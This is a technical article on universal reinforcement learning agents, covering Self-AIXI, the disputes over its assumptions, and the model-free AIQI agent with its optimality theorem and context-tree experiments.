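$$\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi_S}\big[V_\xi^*(h_{<t}) - V_\xi^{\pi_S}(h_{<t})\big] \;\to\; 0$$

This result compares Self-AIXI with AIXI, which can itself stop exploring too early, so it does not imply that Self-AIXI is asymptotically optimal in the true environment. They also proved that Self-AIXI is self-optimising under an extra assumption about its predicted policy, but did not identify an interesting class of environments and policies that meets all the conditions.

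### The two assumptions critics rejected

The main theorem requires the policy class $\mathcal{P}$ to contain Self-AIXI's own policy, which depends on the mixture over that class, so the grain of truth problem arises again. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) objects that the Self-AIXI paper gives no example of such a class, but adds that reflective oracles easily provide one. Wyeth and colleagues have since worked out this solution for environments that use the same oracle as the agent.

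The other assumption is harder to justify. Let $\Delta(h)$ be the value the agent loses after history $h$ by following its predicted policy instead of the optimal one. The theorem assumes that, late enough in the agent's life,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \sum_e \xi(e \mid ha)\,\Delta(hae)\Big] \;\leq\; (1+\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(hae)\big], \qquad 1+\alpha < \frac1\gamma$$

The left side uses the action with the largest expected loss afterwards, and the right side uses the action the agent takes. With a discount factor of 0.9, the left side can be at most about 11% larger than the right. Catt and colleagues conjectured that this condition holds except in exotic cases. Wyeth replies that it "essentially assumes the conclusion" and gives a counterexample in which an agent on an island could swim to a better one but might sink after jumping in.

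Suppose staying gives a reward of 0.5 per step. Jumping and swimming each take one step and give no reward, and the other island then gives 1 per step for ever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the trip is worth 0.81. But if the agent predicts only a 40% chance that it will choose to swim once in the water, jumping is worth 0.32, so it stays. It would in fact swim, since swimming is clearly better at that point, but it never jumps and so never finds this out. The predicted policy loses 0.31 after staying and 0.54 after jumping, far more than an 11% difference.

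AIXI would jump because it assumes that it will carry out its plan, but that assumption can be wrong. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms corrupts its actions. AIXI would keep going back into the rooms, each time expecting to carry out its plan. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn to avoid those rooms.

Wyeth tried to replace the assumption with a simpler one, that the agent is nearly certain it will keep choosing actions by the same rule. The post now marks the proof as broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it does not take.

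### A test of self-prediction

Catt and colleagues tested self-prediction in MC-AIXI-CTW, the approximation of AIXI that uses context trees and sampled futures. The original agent completes each sampled future with random actions. In the new version, a second context tree mixture predicts the agent's actions, and the sampled futures follow those predictions. Each version ran once per task for 10,000 steps, with 500 simulations per step. The table shows the average reward over the last 2,000 steps.

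| Task | Random actions | Predicted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.50 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |

The two versions did not differ significantly in the last two tasks. With a single run per task, even the larger differences are only suggestive. Both versions still search a tree of possible futures, so the experiment shows that self-prediction can help planning but doesn't test whether it can replace planning.

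### AIQI: predicting returns directly

Self-AIXI still needs a model of the environment to evaluate its predicted behaviour. *A Model-Free Universal AI*, by Yegon Kim and Juho Lee, removes that model too. Their agent, Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI), predicts only its return, the discounted reward it will collect over the next $H$ steps:

$$R_{t,H} = (1-\gamma)\big(r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \ldots + \gamma^{H-1} r_{t+H-1}\big), \qquad z_t = \frac{\lfloor M R_{t,H}\rfloor}{M}$$

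The second formula rounds the return down to one of $M$ levels, so the agent has only finitely many outcomes to predict. With $\gamma = 0.5$, $H = 3$ and rewards of 1, 0 and 1, the return is 0.625. With ten levels, $z_t$ is 0.6.

AIQI learns to predict returns much as Solomonoff's method predicts bits. It inserts past returns into its history and predicts the next one, but a return is known only $H$ steps after the action. The agent therefore inserts returns only at every $N$th step. With $H = N = 3$, the end of the sequence at step 10 is

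$$\ldots\, a_7\, z_7\, e_7\, a_8\, e_8\, a_9\, e_9\, a_{10} \;\to\; z_{10}\,?$$

The return $z_7$ depends on the rewards at steps 7, 8 and 9, which the agent has already received. If the interval were 2, the sequence would have to include $z_8$, which depends on the reward at step 10. In general, the last inserted return depends on rewards up to step $t-N+H-1$, which are all available at step $t$ only if $N \geq H$.

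At step 11 the agent needs the returns from steps 8, 5 and 2 instead. It therefore keeps $N$ separate predictors and uses them in turn. Each predictor is a Bayesian mixture of many candidate return predictors, which gain weight when they predict the inserted returns well. Let $\psi$ stand for whichever mixture is in use. The agent estimates the value of each action as

$$\hat Q(h_{<t},a) = \sum_{z} z\;\psi(z \mid h_{<t}a)$$

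With probability $1-\tau$, AIQI takes the action with the highest estimate, and otherwise it picks an action at random, where the exploration rate $\tau$ is constant. It does not simulate percepts or plan.

### What the theorem requires and guarantees

The return from an action depends on what the agent does next, so each of the $N$ mixtures must include the true probabilities of the returns under AIQI's own policy. That policy in turn depends on the mixtures. AIQI therefore has a grain of truth problem even when there are no other agents, whereas AIXI needs only the true environment in its class. Kim and Lee solve the problem with a reflective oracle, which requires the agent to break ties at random.

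Under this condition, AIQI is strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal. With probability 1, its shortfall from the optimal value eventually stays within any margin above $\varepsilon$:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\;\big(V_\mu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^{\text{AIQI}}(h_{<t})\big) \;\leq\; \varepsilon$$

The last column below shows settings that meet the requirements for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$.

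| Setting | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration rate $\tau$ | at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ | 0.001 |
| Return levels $M$ | at least $10/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$ | 1,000 |
| Return horizon $H$ | leaves at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ of the discount weight | 66 |
| Interval $N$ | at least $H + \log_\gamma(\varepsilon/5)$ | 104 |

The proof starts from the fact that AIQI's predicted returns converge to the truth along the path the agent follows, as AIXI's estimate of its own value does. To compare itself with the optimal policy, the agent also needs accurate values along paths it rarely takes. Constant exploration helps because, with two actions, AIQI takes each action with probability at least $\tau/2$, so every short plan has at least some fixed probability of being carried out. A large error along such a plan would cause an error in the agent's predictions of its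 own future, and those errors vanish.

This is why $N$ must exceed $H$ in the proof. The argument extends up to $N-H$ steps ahead, and the extra steps ensure that every inserted return the predictors need along the way is already known.

Once the estimates are accurate, AIQI nearly always takes an action that is almost the best, given how it will behave later. Let $\delta_1$ be the value it loses by not taking the best such action, and $\delta_\infty$ its full shortfall from the optimal policy. Then

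$$\delta_\infty(h) \;\leq\; \delta_1(h) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta_\infty(hae)\big]$$

where $a$ is the action for which the optimal policy and AIQI differ most in value. Applying this inequality to its own last term, $L = N-H+1$ times in all, leaves $\gamma^L$ plus a discounted sum of one-step losses. In the example, $L$ is 39 and $\gamma^{39}$ is about 0.016. Rounding, the limited horizon and exploration cost up to 0.006 per step, or about 0.06 after discounting. The total is below 0.1, with some room for prediction errors.

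In the island example, AIQI would occasionally jump by chance. Once in the water, it would usually swim, so its estimate of the value of jumping would rise until it jumped on purpose. Kim and Lee show that exploring at a fixed rate also makes Self-AIXI asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal, without the disputed assumption about unlikely actions. Its policy class must still contain its own policy.

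The theorem gives no useful rate of learning. In the example with two actions, a particular 39-step plan may have a probability as low as $0.0005^{39}$, or about $10^{-129}$, and the proof requires prediction errors to fall to roughly that size before the bound applies. The proof also requires a bounded horizon, so it covers geometric discounting but not weights such as $1/t^2$.

Constant exploration has its own risk. In the lever example, where pulling the right lever might end all reward, AIQI would pull it within about 2,000 steps on average, whatever it had learned about the danger. If the lever did end all reward, AIQI would receive none from then on but would still count as asymptotically optimal.

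### Learning from another agent's behaviour

AIXI's self-optimising property also covers histories that another policy, the historic policy, produced. AIQI can lack this property.

Kim and Lee prove this with a game that restarts every few steps and gives a reward only at the end of each round. The reward is 1 if the agent takes action 1 at every step. If it starts with action 1 but later takes another action, it gets 0. If it starts with any other action, it gets a reward between 0 and 1, say 0.3. The historic policy often starts with action 1 but then sticks to it only 15% of the time.

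AIQI correctly learns from these rounds that starting with action 1 has earned 0.15 on average, against 0.3 for the other actions. It therefore starts with one of the others and forgoes a reward of 1. Its estimate is the wrong one for this choice because it assumes that the historic policy continues. AIXI would use the same data to learn the rules of the game and then plan to take action 1 throughout.

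Q-learning would also succeed if its state included the step of the round and whether all actions so far had been 1. Its update uses the value of the best next action rather than the one the historic policy took. Because the historic policy sometimes completes the sequence, the reward of 1 would spread back through the table to the first step.

### AIQI in practice

Kim and Lee also built AIQI-CTW, which uses context trees to predict returns, and compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on three of that agent's original tasks. Each experiment used eight random seeds.

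| Task | Return horizon and interval | Return levels | Context in bits | Simulations per step, MC-AIXI-CTW only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 4 | 9 | 32 | 200 |
| Kuhn poker | 2 | 9 | 42 | 200 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 12 | 13 | 96 | 40 |

AIQI-CTW ran for 100,000 steps and MC-AIXI-CTW for 10,000, because planning makes each MC-AIXI-CTW step much slower. The paper reports learning curves instead of final scores. For the same computing time, AIQI-CTW did better on all three tasks.

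The comparison mainly shows that skipping the search saves time. MC-AIXI-CTW ran far fewer simulations on two of the tasks, and trained far less in poker, than in its earlier near-optimal runs. Kim and Lee acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation. Their own agent also departs from the theorem by setting $N = H$ without the extra steps the proof needs, and by exploring at a rate that starts near 100% and falls to 1%.

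### What each agent needs to know

In a finite MDP, Q-learning needs very little. For the lock with a display, it stores six numbers, one for each of three states and two buttons, and updates one of them after every press. It can do so because the estimate for the next state can stand in for all later rewards. The other agents need stronger assumptions or more knowledge:

| Agent | What it starts with | What must be true | How it chooses |
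|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning in a finite MDP | The current state | The agent keeps trying every action in every state | Highest entry in the table |
| Q-learning on histories | A map from histories to states | Optimal values depend only on the state, and visits recur as in an MDP | Highest entry in the table |
| AIXI | A prior over environments | The class contains the environment | Full planning |
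| Self-AIXI | Priors over environments and policies | The classes contain the environment and its own policy | One step, then predicted behaviour |
| AIQI | A prior over return predictors | The class contains the returns under its own policy | Highest predicted return, with constant exploration |

AIQI drops the explicit model but keeps the universal prior, so dropping the model does not make it easier to compute exactly. It also has no recurring states whose values it could reuse. In the example with $\gamma = 0.9$, it waits 66 steps for each complete return, whereas Q-learning can learn from a single step.

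AIQI is model-free by design, although a program in its class may predict returns by simulating the whole environment together with the agent's policy. Such a program would gain weight if its predictions were good, but AIQI would receive only the predicted returns and could not use the simulation to plan.
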